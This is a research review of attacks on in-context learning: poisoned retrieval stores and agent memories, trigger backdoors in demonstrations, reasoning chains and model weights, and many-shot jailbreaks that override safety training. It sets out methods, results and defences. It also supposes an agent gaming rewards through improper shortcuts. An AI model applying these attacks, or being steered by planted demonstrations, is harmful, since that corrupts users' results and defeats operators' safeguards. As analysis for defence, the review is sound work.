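Other collections grow through use. A help desk might draw demonstrations from its resolved tickets, or a shop from its customer reviews, so anyone who can open a ticket or post a review can add to the collection. In retrieval-based in-context learning, software selects the stored examples most similar to each query and puts them in the prompt, usually without anyone reviewing the selection. An agent that reuses records of its past tasks retrieves them from its own memory in much the same way.

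### One poisoned record, from store to wrong answer

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to sort reviews into positive and negative, and passes the negative ones to its staff. The shop keeps a collection of 50,000 past reviews, and its software labels each one based on the customer's star rating.

A seller who wants to hide complaints about a kettle posts a review that describes an overheating handle but gives the kettle five stars. The software saves the text with the label "Positive". Later, a customer complains about the same fault. The retriever converts the complaint into a vector and selects the eight stored reviews with the closest vectors. The planted review is one of them, because it describes the same fault in the same product. The template places it in the prompt with its false label. The model may then label the complaint "Positive", and the staff would never see it.

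This attack can easily fail. The shop might reject the record, the retriever might select other reviews, or the seven correct demonstrations might outweigh the false one. A serious attacker would therefore plant several false records.

Retrieval gives those few records much more influence. If the shop chose eight demonstrations at random from 50,000 reviews, ten of them planted, about one prompt in 625 would include a planted review. With retrieval, the same ten could fill every slot in prompts about that kettle and never appear in other prompts. The shop's overall accuracy would hardly change, so routine monitoring could miss the problem. *Data Poisoning for In-Context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar threat, in which an attacker alters the stored reviews of one brand.

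### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

He, Xu and colleagues designed an attack called ICLPoison to make a model generally worse at a task. The attacker can edit part of the example store but does not know which model the victim uses, what the queries will be, or how many demonstrations the prompt will hold. Because the queries are unknown, the attacker cannot search for edits that produce a wrong answer, as in advICL, and must instead try to distort the model's internal representation of each example.

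Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Earlier research found that the hidden states for the last token of the prompt carry information about the task that the model has picked up from the demonstrations. He, Xu and colleagues first tested this by adding random noise to these hidden states in Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when they added noise to all the layers rather than only the most informative one.

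They therefore designed the attack to change every layer. The attacker puts one stored example in front of a stand-in query, runs a freely available model, and records the hidden state *h* at each layer *l*. For an original text *x* and an edited text *x′*, the distortion is

D(x, x′) = min over l of ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

Dividing each vector by its length makes the layers comparable. The attacker looks for the edit that maximizes D, the smallest change in any layer, so an edit that barely changes even one layer gives a low D. The attacker keeps the label the same and may replace up to five words with synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end.

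The table shows percent accuracy with five demonstrations drawn at random from a store in which the attacker has edited every example. AG News is a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics. The attacker prepared the edits for the two GPT models using Llama-2-7B.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
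| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-3.5, SST-2 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5, AG News | 85.6 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, SST-2 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, AG News | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

Llama-2-7B's 18.5% accuracy on SST-2 is surprisingly low, because the task has only two labels and guessing would give about 50%. The model must have either reversed the labels or produced text that was neither label. The second seems more likely, since ICLPoison does not aim at any particular answer. If so, an operator would soon notice that the classifier had stopped returning valid labels. ICLPoison also reduced accuracy much more than advICL, which left the same model with about 61% on SST-2 in Yu and colleagues' tests, even though advICL tailors its edits to each query. ICLPoison's looser limits on editing may explain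 some of the difference, because five words can be a large part of a short review.

GPT-4 lost much less. Averaged over the study's five datasets, it lost 10.6 percentage points to synonyms, 11.3 to added tokens and 8.9 to character changes. It lost 4.2 to random labels, which need no search. He, Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as particularly susceptible to character changes, but on average these did less damage than synonyms or added tokens.

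A real attacker would rarely control the whole store. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by just over 7 points when 10% of the examples were poisoned, and by about 15 points when 20% were. If five demonstrations are drawn at random, 41% of prompts will contain at least one poisoned example at the 10% rate, and 67% will at the 20% rate. The attack requires little knowledge of the victim's system, but poisoning 10% of a store of 50,000 records means planting 5,000 of them. Few outsiders could do that, although the publisher of a dataset could.

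Paraphrasing the stored examples offers some protection. When GPT-4 paraphrased poisoned examples, accuracy on SST-2 recovered to 80.2% if the attack had added tokens and 60.2% if it had changed characters. Accuracy reached only 52.1%, about the same as guessing, if the attack had substituted synonyms, probably because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the substituted words. Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.1%.

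Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, tested this kind of poisoning on tweets about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. They replaced words with synonyms or inserted negations in the demonstrations. They report major disruption because 67% of the predicted labels changed, but accuracy rose from 33.35% to 36.86%.

Both figures are close to what random guessing would produce. With three labels, a random guess is right a third of the time, and two independent guesses differ two-thirds of the time. The paper also mentions a placeholder function that simulated the model's predictions "for demonstration purposes", which may be where the numbers come from. The defence it tested flagged the same 874 examples whether 25% or 100% of the store was poisoned, because it always removed roughly the 2% that looked most unusual. The study provides no good evidence about the attack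 or the defence.

### Does retrieval make a model safer?

Yu and colleagues also compared randomly chosen demonstrations with retrieved ones on Llama-2-7B. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare vectors. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over six datasets. The first row is also averaged over three attacks that edit the query.

| Attack | Random choice | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
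|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited queries | 58.98% | 54.85% | 54.94% | 54.11% |
| advICL edits to demonstrations | 24.13% | 27.68% | 31.49% | 31.25% |
| Swapped labels | 88.78% | 90.59% | 91.22% | 88.87% |
| Swapped labels, second version | 59.84% | 53.02% | 54.55% | 56.42% |

Retrieval helped slightly against edited queries, with the best retriever lowering the attack success rate by 4.87 percentage points. A typo or an odd synonym probably matters less when the prompt contains clean examples on the same subject.

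Retrieval does not always increase the risk from altered demonstrations. The paper's summary reports that retrieval raised the attack success rate by 2%, but the effect varied by attack. Retrieval made advICL 3.6 to 7.4 points more successful and one of the two label-swapping attacks less successful. Much of that decrease came from TREC, the question-sorting dataset, where the success rate fell from 40.58% to 10% or less.

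kNN-ICL, which uses stored examples differently, did much worse, losing 77.20% of its accuracy on average against advICL. It saves the model's output probabilities for each stored example, finds the examples whose probabilities are closest to the query's, and blends their labels into the final answer.

These tests do not cover the whole process from the example store to the model's answer. The attacks on demonstrations altered examples that the system was already using, so they do not show how often a retriever would pick a planted record. Only one attack targeted the store itself, and it used unrelated material and did little damage.

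The same paper proposes DARD, a training-free defence against edited queries. The developer runs known attacks on the stored examples, keeps the edited versions that fool the model, and adds them to the store with their correct labels. When an attacked query arrives, the retriever can find examples with similar edits and correct labels. At most one version of each example may appear in a prompt, because the retriever otherwise tended to fill the prompt with near-copies.

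For RTE, which has two labels, Yu and colleagues added 16,206 edited examples. The average success rate of the three query attacks was 74.08% without DARD and 58.53% with it, slightly below the 60.47% they obtained by fine-tuning the model on attacked examples. They highlight this improvement of roughly 15 points, but it compares an undefended system using BM25 with a defended one using SBERT. When both systems used the same retriever, the success rate fell by about 11 points with BM25, 30 with SBERT and 11 with Instructor.

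Even with the best version of DARD, accuracy under attack was only about 30%, well below guessing. The defence also used the same three attacks it was later tested against, and Yu and colleagues did not test it against poisoned demonstrations. It would probably not help against those, because it relies on the store being trustworthy.

### Triggers in correctly labelled examples

An attacker who lowers a model's accuracy risks discovery. A backdoor avoids this risk by leaving the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in the query. It suits someone who wants a particular text misclassified, such as a spammer who can add the trigger to each message.

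*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor called ICLAttack that uses only correct labels. To make a model call positive reviews negative, the attacker adds the same bland sentence to the end of several negative demonstrations. Because the sentence appears only with the label "Negative", the model associates the two and labels a positive review negative when it ends with that sentence.

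The success rate is the share of texts outside the target class that the model put in that class once the trigger was present. On SST-2, the rate was 93.18% for OPT-13B and 86.58% for Falcon-180B, the largest model tested. Accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall for either model. The average success rate for Meta's OPT models over three datasets was 95.0%.

That average includes results from OLID, a dataset of offensive messages, but these results are weaker evidence for the attack than they appear. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 858 messages, of which 239 lie outside the target class. OPT-1.3B's accuracy without an attack, 72.14%, is exactly what a model would score by giving every message the target label. Such a model would have an attack success rate of 100% even without an attack. The SST-2 results avoid this problem because the models were right about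 90% of the time.

The attack's success depended on the trigger's position. For OPT-6.7B on SST-2, the success rate fell from 99.78% with the trigger at the end of the texts to 36.19% at the beginning and 19.80% at random positions. A trigger at the end is next to the label, which probably makes the association easier to learn. The attack also needed more than four poisoned demonstrations to stay above 90%, so a single poisoned record in a large store would be unlikely to have this effect.

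Onion, a filter that looks for odd words, reduced the attack's average success rate on SST-2 only from 94.25% to 86.97%, because every word in the trigger sentence is ordinary. Another defence, which rewrites the text, reduced it to 67.65% but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 12.59 points. *ICLShield* (2025), which claims to be the first defence designed for backdoors in demonstrations, explains the attack as a competition between the real task and the backdoor, both of which the model learns from the same prompt. The paper derives an upper limit on the attack's success that depends on which of the two the model favours.

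ICLAttack assumes that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the demonstrations, while users can only submit queries. An outsider would rarely have that much access, and an insider who had it could change the output directly. A second version uses an unusual prompt template as the trigger and applies it to the user's query as well, which makes the assumption even harder to satisfy. The first version is more plausible if the attacker publishes a set of demonstrations for others to use. Anyone inspecting the labels would find nothing wrong, and the attacker could later submit texts with the trigger as an ordinary user.

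### Triggers in reasoning steps

Simple backdoors work poorly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Xiang and colleagues added a trigger to the questions in some demonstrations and replaced the answers with wrong ones. On six sets of mathematical, common-sense and symbolic problems, the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. The correct reasoning in the demonstrations still led to the correct answer, so the model had little basis for connecting the trigger with the wrong one.

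BadChain connects the trigger to a changed answer by adding a reasoning step. Its poisoned demonstrations contain the trigger, the original reasoning, the extra step, and the answer that follows from it. In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1. When a new question contained the trigger, the model usually worked out the right answer and then multiplied it. When asked to interpret the trigger phrase, GPT-4 connected it with the extra operation, but it gave the phrase no significant role if the demonstrations lacked that step.

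The average success rate was 97.0% for GPT-4, 87.1% for PaLM 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5 and 76.6% for Llama 2. These figures count all responses that contain the extra step, even if the final number is not the one the attacker intended. The share with the exact intended answer averaged about 83% for GPT-4 and 38% for Llama 2, whose share was lower partly because it often made other mistakes. The other responses with the extra step could still serve an attacker who only wants wrong answers.

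Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. Their results fit this but cover only four models. Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one, a standard way to improve reliability, left the attack's success rate the same or higher in 41 of 48 comparisons, since the same poisoned demonstrations influenced all ten answers.

As with ICLAttack, the trigger's position sometimes mattered. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's rate was 97.0% with the trigger at the end of the question, 10% at the beginning and 6% in the middle. On the common-sense tasks, the extra step still appeared in nearly every response wherever the trigger was.

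Shuffling the words of the reasoning in every demonstration largely stopped the attack but often damaged the model's own reasoning. On GSM8K, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.4%, but accuracy on clean prompts fell from 91.2% to 53.5%. On the two common-sense tasks, the success rate fell to 5.3% and 0.7%, while accuracy dropped by only about 4 points. Xiang and colleagues describe the defence as ineffective overall, but it looks reasonable for these two tasks.

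BadChain's attacker must alter the demonstrations and also put the trigger in the user's question. The paper suggests that the attacker could be a malicious prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. An interceptor could just as well rewrite the question or the answer, so the backdoor adds little in that case. A prompt-writing service fits this attack better, provided it also controls how the final prompt is assembled.

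Chaudhari and colleagues object to this whole line of work for the same reason: the attacker must intervene while the model is in use, by changing the user's input, the system prompt or the demonstrations. Their objection also covers two later attacks. SABER extended backdoored reasoning to code generation and worked across different models, while DarkMind hid backdoors in customised versions of language models. A published collection of solved programming problems would be a more realistic way to attack code generation, because a developer might copy demonstrations from it without running or reading each program.

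### Agent memory as an example store

An agent's memory may be more exposed to poisoning than a developer's list of demonstrations. A typical record holds a request, the steps the agent took and the result, a format close to that of BadChain's demonstrations. The agent may copy the recorded steps when it receives a similar request.

Write access is also easier to get. If the agent saves each completed task, anyone who can give it a task can add a record without editing the prompt. The danger is greatest when several users share one memory, because one user's record can appear in another user's prompt. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker would need an indirect route, such as a web page or email that the agent reads while working for the victim.

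The success rates of BadChain and ICLAttack do not directly apply to attacks through an agent's saved records, because researchers wrote those poisoned demonstrations themselves and placed them in the prompt. An attacker working through an agent must first get it to carry out and save the faulty steps, and the retriever must then select that record for someone else's request. The victim would also have to include the trigger in the request, although an attacker could choose a product name or topic that users would mention anyway. But a false record might need no trigger if it is the closest match to a common request.

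A developer can reduce the risk by keeping users' memories separate and recording where each entry came from. Saving only successful tasks helps less if the agent decides which tasks succeeded, since it may approve its own faulty steps.

### Backdoors in the weights

A trustworthy example store does not protect against a backdoor already in the model. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who publishes a modified model. The victim supplies clean demonstrations and an ordinary prompt. The attacker does not know how the victim will word the prompt, so the backdoor has to work with many prompt formats.

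The attacker fine-tunes an existing model on a mixture of normal examples and examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's other abilities, which might give the attack away. The training therefore minimises

loss = prediction error on the mixture + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖

where θ holds the original weights, θ̂ the new ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty also helped the backdoor work with prompts that the attacker had not used in training.

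The table shows the share of texts from other classes that each model assigned to the target class when the trigger was present. All the test prompts used wording that was absent from the attacker's training.

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| AG News | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| DBpedia | 2% | 9% | 81% |
| TREC | 59% | 37% | 100% |

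The backdoor worked most reliably in the largest model on three of the four tasks. In a separate test on film reviews, the attack's success rate on that model stayed above 90% with all 12 new prompts. Across prompts, the backdoor tended to work best where the model was most accurate, so a developer who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is also likely to choose one with which the backdoor works well.

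The penalty did not preserve all of the model's other abilities. After the researchers added the film-review backdoor to the 6-billion-parameter model, its score for translating German into English fell from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Testing translation would reveal the drop, but a buyer who only wanted a review classifier might not run that test.

This attack needs no access to the victim's prompt or example store. The attacker's main obstacle is persuading people to adopt the model. A user who can download the weights can also counter the attack with a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 500 training steps reduced the success rate from 97% to 13% with web text and 6% with books, close to the original model's 6%. Wikipedia text reduced it only to 37%.

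A user who can reach the model only through an online service has to rely on the prompt to counter a backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding the trigger to clean demonstrations, while keeping their correct labels, weakened the backdoor by showing the model that the trigger was unrelated to the label. The effect was smaller in larger models, and the user would already have to know the trigger.

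## Harmful examples that override safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call an input that defeats this training a jailbreak. An attacker can attempt one by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant grants harmful requests, then adding the real request at the end. These demonstrations make the model more likely to comply, while its safety training makes it more likely to refuse.

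The attacker here is usually the person making the request, who writes the whole prompt and so does not need to poison an example store or plant a trigger. Harmful requests have no correct label to check answers against, so each study needs a judge, usually another model, to decide whether an answer complies. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, according to the judge.

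### Few-shot attacks

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested their In-Context Attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The attack puts up to 20 demonstrations of compliance before a harmful request. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities. The demonstrations can be about a different subject from the request, so the attacker can reuse one set for many requests.

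The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests, averaged over three runs. A judging model and a search for refusal phrases assessed each answer, and a person decided when the results differed.

| Shots | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
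| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The gaps mark prompts that did not fit in a model's context window. The three smaller models had windows of 4,096 tokens, enough for 15 demonstrations, or 10 for Llama-2 because its standard system message is very long.

GPT-4 looked by far the safest of the four models with five demonstrations, but it was almost as vulnerable as Vicuna with 15. On HarmBench, a second benchmark with its own judging model, 20 demonstrations raised GPT-4's attack success rate from 11% to 65%. This was lower than its rate on AdvBench, perhaps partly because the demonstrations answered requests taken from AdvBench and so probably resembled that benchmark's tests more closely.

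Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results in *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*. Harmful demonstrations worked on Vicuna-7B and on Starling-7B, another small chat model, but not on Llama models. This seems to conflict with the 58% that Wei and colleagues report for Llama-2. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. In Wei and colleagues' results, Llama-2 answered no requests after one demonstration and only 12% after five, so an experiment with few demonstrations could easily miss the effect.

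### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research. In the full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the longer windows that followed to test prompts with up to 256 demonstrations. Most of their experiments were on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023.

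The test questions covered three kinds of behaviour. Some were requests that break AI companies' usage policies. Others were yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The rest were harmless questions, to which a jailbroken model replied with insults.

The table shows how often Claude 2.0 complied with the first kind of question, in percent.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
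|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about 12 labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers, so rates of 1% or 2% may be judging errors. The rise from 16 shots onwards is much too large to be explained by such errors.

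In tests by Anil and colleagues, the attack never succeeded on dangerous requests with 5 shots. With 205 shots, it succeeded 39% of the time for violence and hate, and no more than 73% of the time in any category. Their summary that the attack works consistently with 256 shots is therefore generous for these requests, although the success rate was still rising and they saw no plateau in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to produce, with a success rate that passed 50% with about 8 shots and 90% with 256.

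The attack became possible only when context windows grew longer. If the 205-shot prompts were the longest ones, each demonstration took about 340 tokens, so a 4,000-token window would have held about 12. With so few demonstrations, Claude 2.0 refused almost every dangerous request.

The researchers compared models using the personality questions. About 128 shots were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful behaviour, and with more shots all five gave psychopathic answers nearly 100% of the time. This shows that the weakness was not specific to one company's training. But a yes/no question only requires the model to pick the answer that fits the pattern, much as in the experiments with flipped labels. These rates therefore do not show how often GPT-4 would have given detailed help with something dangerous.

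A separate group within the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with its own code. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 harmful requests after 128 shots, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark's published results. The 31% is lower than the average of about 46% across the four categories in the table at 128 shots. The researchers think it may be an underestimate because some kinds of harm were rare in HarmBench and therefore in the demonstrations.

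### The power law

An attack's success rate provides little information when the model refuses nearly every request. Claude 2.0 complied with no requests about violence and hate at 4 or 16 shots, although the longer prompt might have brought it closer to complying. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful answer.

They used the negative logarithm of this probability, which is large when the answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of demonstrations *n*:

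−E[ log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations) ] = C · n^(−α) + K

The intercept *C* sets how difficult the attack is at the start. The exponent *α* sets how fast each added demonstration erodes that difficulty. *K* is a floor that the score approaches but never goes below, however long the prompt. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(score) = log C − α · log n

which is a straight line with slope −*α* on a plot with logarithmic axes.

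An example with invented numbers shows why the two parameters matter differently. Suppose *K* is zero and an attacker wants to bring the score down to 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Solving for *n* gives

n = (C / 2)^(1/α)

With *C* = 20 and *α* = 0.5, the attacker needs 10², or 100, demonstrations. Doubling *C*, the starting difficulty, to 40 quadruples this to 20², or 400. Halving *α* to 0.25 while keeping *C* at 20 raises it to 10⁴, or 10,000. If *α* were zero, adding demonstrations would not help, and if *K* were above 2, no prompt could reach the target.

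A higher intercept therefore only delays the attack, and a longer context window can cancel the delay. This is a concern because ordinary safety training mostly raised the intercept in the study's models and left the exponent about the same. Changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue also moved the intercept but had little effect on the exponent.

The paper describes the intercept as the difficulty with no demonstrations, but this is only approximate. In the formula, *C* + *K* is the score with one demonstration, and the score with none would be infinite. An appendix offers a version that stays finite:

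score = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where *n_c* is one more number to fit. It described the results for small *n* better on the psychopathy questions, although a formula with an extra parameter nearly always fits better, as the researchers acknowledge.

The measured curves for dangerous requests were much flatter than the one in the example. With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, the score would fall to an eighth of its value between 1 and 64 demonstrations. In the published plots, it fell only from roughly 560 to 400 over that range. These scores are high because they sum the improbability of every token in a long answer. On the yes/no questions, which have very short answers, scores fell by several orders of magnitude.

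A score of 400 means the model would practically never write that exact answer, but it may well comply using different wording. The law therefore describes how the attack gets stronger but does not directly give a success rate. To predict when a model will start to comply, a researcher would also have to find out which scores correspond to compliance for that type of request. The paper's curves have no error bars, which makes it harder to judge how well the law would hold for much longer prompts.

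Ackerman and Panickssery found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from another company, using three sets of undesirable answers. Prompts with zero or four demonstrations were mostly ineffective, while prompts with 48, the most that reliably fit, often produced inappropriate answers. The law is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude 2.0, though the original experiments used far more demonstrations, numbering in the hundreds.

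### Harmless tasks follow the same pattern

Anil and colleagues found power laws in ordinary in-context learning too. They gave the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six harmless question-answering datasets, covering trivia, common sense and logical reasoning. As the number of demonstrations grew, the scores of the correct answers fell in the same way as those of harmful answers.

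They take this as some evidence that jailbreaks of this kind use the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer could not easily remove these jailbreaks without damaging in-context learning. However, similar curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. The two sets of curves also come from different stages of training, since the harmless tasks were tested on a model that had not yet had safety training.

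### Larger models

Anil and colleagues tested models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, on the task of producing insults. Larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. They had larger exponents, so each added demonstration had more effect. The result fits the earlier finding that larger models are more likely to adopt flipped labels, and suggests the weakness could grow as models improve.

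The effect of model size on the speed of learning seems to depend on the task. In the same paper, a single exponent fit all model sizes on two harmless datasets, one of school mathematics and one of questions that invite common misconceptions, and only the floor changed with size. That simpler law did not fit the psychopathy questions.

Later work also shows that a larger model can learn more from harmful demonstrations and still be safer overall. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested models that read both images and text. With 12 text demonstrations, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 72% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 21% to 60% for the 30-billion-parameter version, increases of about 35 and 39 points. In terms of the power law, a model can have a better intercept and a worse exponent.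 However, success rates do not measure either parameter directly, and the tests also used adversarial perturbations, small changes to the input that make an attack stronger.

### Topics missing from the demonstrations

Someone who wants dangerous information usually cannot write demonstrations that contain it, so the attack would be much less useful if it only worked on topics the demonstrations covered.

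Anil and colleagues tested this with requests about deception. Demonstrations only from the discrimination category had no effect on these requests, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones about deception. The model seems to have learned something narrow from the discrimination demonstrations, such as how to answer one type of question, and a more general habit of compliance from the mixed set.

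Deception was a favourable case for the attack. When the researchers repeated the test on all four categories, each time leaving out demonstrations from the request's own category, the attack became weaker in most of them but still improved steadily as they added demonstrations. In the HarmBench tests, demonstrations from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially in shorter prompts. On-topic examples therefore work best, but a long and varied set can partly replace them. The researchers suggest that one such set, if long enough, might work for any request, though they did not build one.

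Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the demonstrations cover more harm categories. With the number of text demonstrations fixed at eight, increasing the number of categories from one to eight raised the success rate from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Gemini-3.5.

In all these tests, the final request was harmful. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines more broadly whether demonstrations of one narrow kind of bad behaviour also change a model's answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment and first saw it in fine-tuned models. The paper describes earlier work in which demonstrations also caused it, and instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

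### The number of examples or the length of the prompt

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and length alone could weaken safety training. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They concluded that length was the main factor. In prompts of equal length, the number of examples made little difference, and harmless examples sometimes worked as well as harmful ones. The attacks' success rate often fell at intermediate lengths and recovered near the maximum. Examples on a mix of topics were not consistently more effective than examples on a single topic.

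These results seriously challenge the idea that the model simply learns to comply from examples of compliance. But most of the tests also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so they measured the combined effect of that instruction and a long prompt. Basic many-shot jailbreaking does not include such an instruction. When the tests used an ordinary instruction instead, the models mostly resisted.

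Length alone also cannot explain the results for Claude 2.0, because many demonstrations about discrimination had no effect on its responses to requests about deception, while a varied set worked. Kim and colleagues also found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones on a Llama model without instruction tuning, as the learning account predicts. Both effects probably exist, with their relative importance depending on the model and the rest of the prompt. The conflicting findings about topic may also come from the examples themselves. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets and suggest that the models may have been less affected by material they had already seen.

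### Access and the age of the evidence

The basic attack needs a programming interface that lets the customer write the whole conversation, including the assistant's side. According to Anil and colleagues, consumer applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented replies. This restriction stops most casual users from using the attack, but not developers, who have legitimate reasons to supply earlier turns of a conversation.

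A long series of bad examples could also build up without anyone writing one on purpose. Anil and colleagues suggest that an agent working towards a goal might find that improper shortcuts earn rewards, and that the record of these successes in its context might then override its safety training. They did not test this. Such a failure would be more worrying than a deliberate jailbreak, since restricting who can write the assistant's replies would not prevent it.

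The original experiments all used models from 2023, and Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing and added protections to its own systems. The measured rates therefore describe only those models, but the effect has not disappeared. Zhang and colleagues report that increasing the number of text demonstrations from zero to 12 raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 11% to 47%, in tests that again included adversarial perturbations.

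## Theories of why examples in the prompt can redirect a model

Demonstrations can undo the effect of safety training without changing the model's weights. Researchers explain this in two main ways. The Bayesian account treats demonstrations as evidence about which behaviour is expected, so enough of them can outweigh the model's initial preference for refusing. The optimisation account likens reading demonstrations to fine-tuning on them. Nobody has proved either account for a large commercial model, and most of the exact mathematical results come from much simpler models that learn linear rules.

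### Demonstrations as evidence

Zhang and colleagues describe a safety-trained model as a mixture of two modes of behaviour. In the safe mode it will probably refuse a harmful request, and in the harmful mode it will probably comply. Safety training makes the harmful mode improbable but does not remove it. Let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before any demonstrations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds after demonstrations d₁ to dₙ:

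odds(harmful) = λ/(1 − λ) × P(d₁, …, dₙ | harmful) / P(d₁, …, dₙ | safe)

The second factor compares how well the two modes predict the demonstrations. An exchange in which an assistant grants a harmful request is more probable in the harmful mode, so it raises the odds. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of its members, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

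log-odds = log( λ/(1 − λ) ) + Σᵢ log[ P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁, harmful) / P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁, safe) ]

If each demonstration adds about the same amount of evidence, *w*, this simplifies to

log-odds = log( λ/(1 − λ) ) + n·w

and the probability of the harmful mode is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as *n* grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.001 and *w* is 0.5, so that each demonstration multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The log-odds start at −6.9. The probability of the harmful mode is 13% after 10 demonstrations, slightly over 50% after 14, and 96% after 20. Now suppose that better safety training lowers λ to one in a million. The log-odds then start at −13.8, and the harmful mode becomes more likely than not after about 28 demonstrations. Making the harmful mode a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of demonstrations needed, because the formula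 uses the logarithm of the prior.

The attack's success rate depends on more than the mode. If the model complies with probability p_s in the safe mode and p_h in the harmful mode, then

success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode)

so no number of demonstrations can raise the success rate above p_h.

Demonstrations of refusal count as evidence against complying. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples among eight text demonstrations. With two harmful and six benign examples, attack success rates were close to those with no demonstrations: 12% versus 11% on GPT-5.4, 17% versus 19% on Gemini-3.5, and 26% versus 21% on Qwen3-VL-8B. If two harmful examples roughly cancel six benign ones, each harmful example carries about three times as much weight as a benign one. This estimate is crude because Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the harmful examples with adversarial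 perturbations.

The formula adds up evidence, so it should matter little whether the demonstrations arrive together or over several turns of a conversation. On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight text demonstrations had a success rate of 47% when spread over several turns and 53% in a single turn. Combining the demonstrations with a second, unrelated jailbreak should also reduce the number an attacker needs. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot jailbreaking with an attack that puts two of the model's objectives in conflict, which raised the probability of a harmful answer at every prompt length. They got mixed results when they added optimised suffixes, perhaps because such a suffix works only at particular positions in the prompt.

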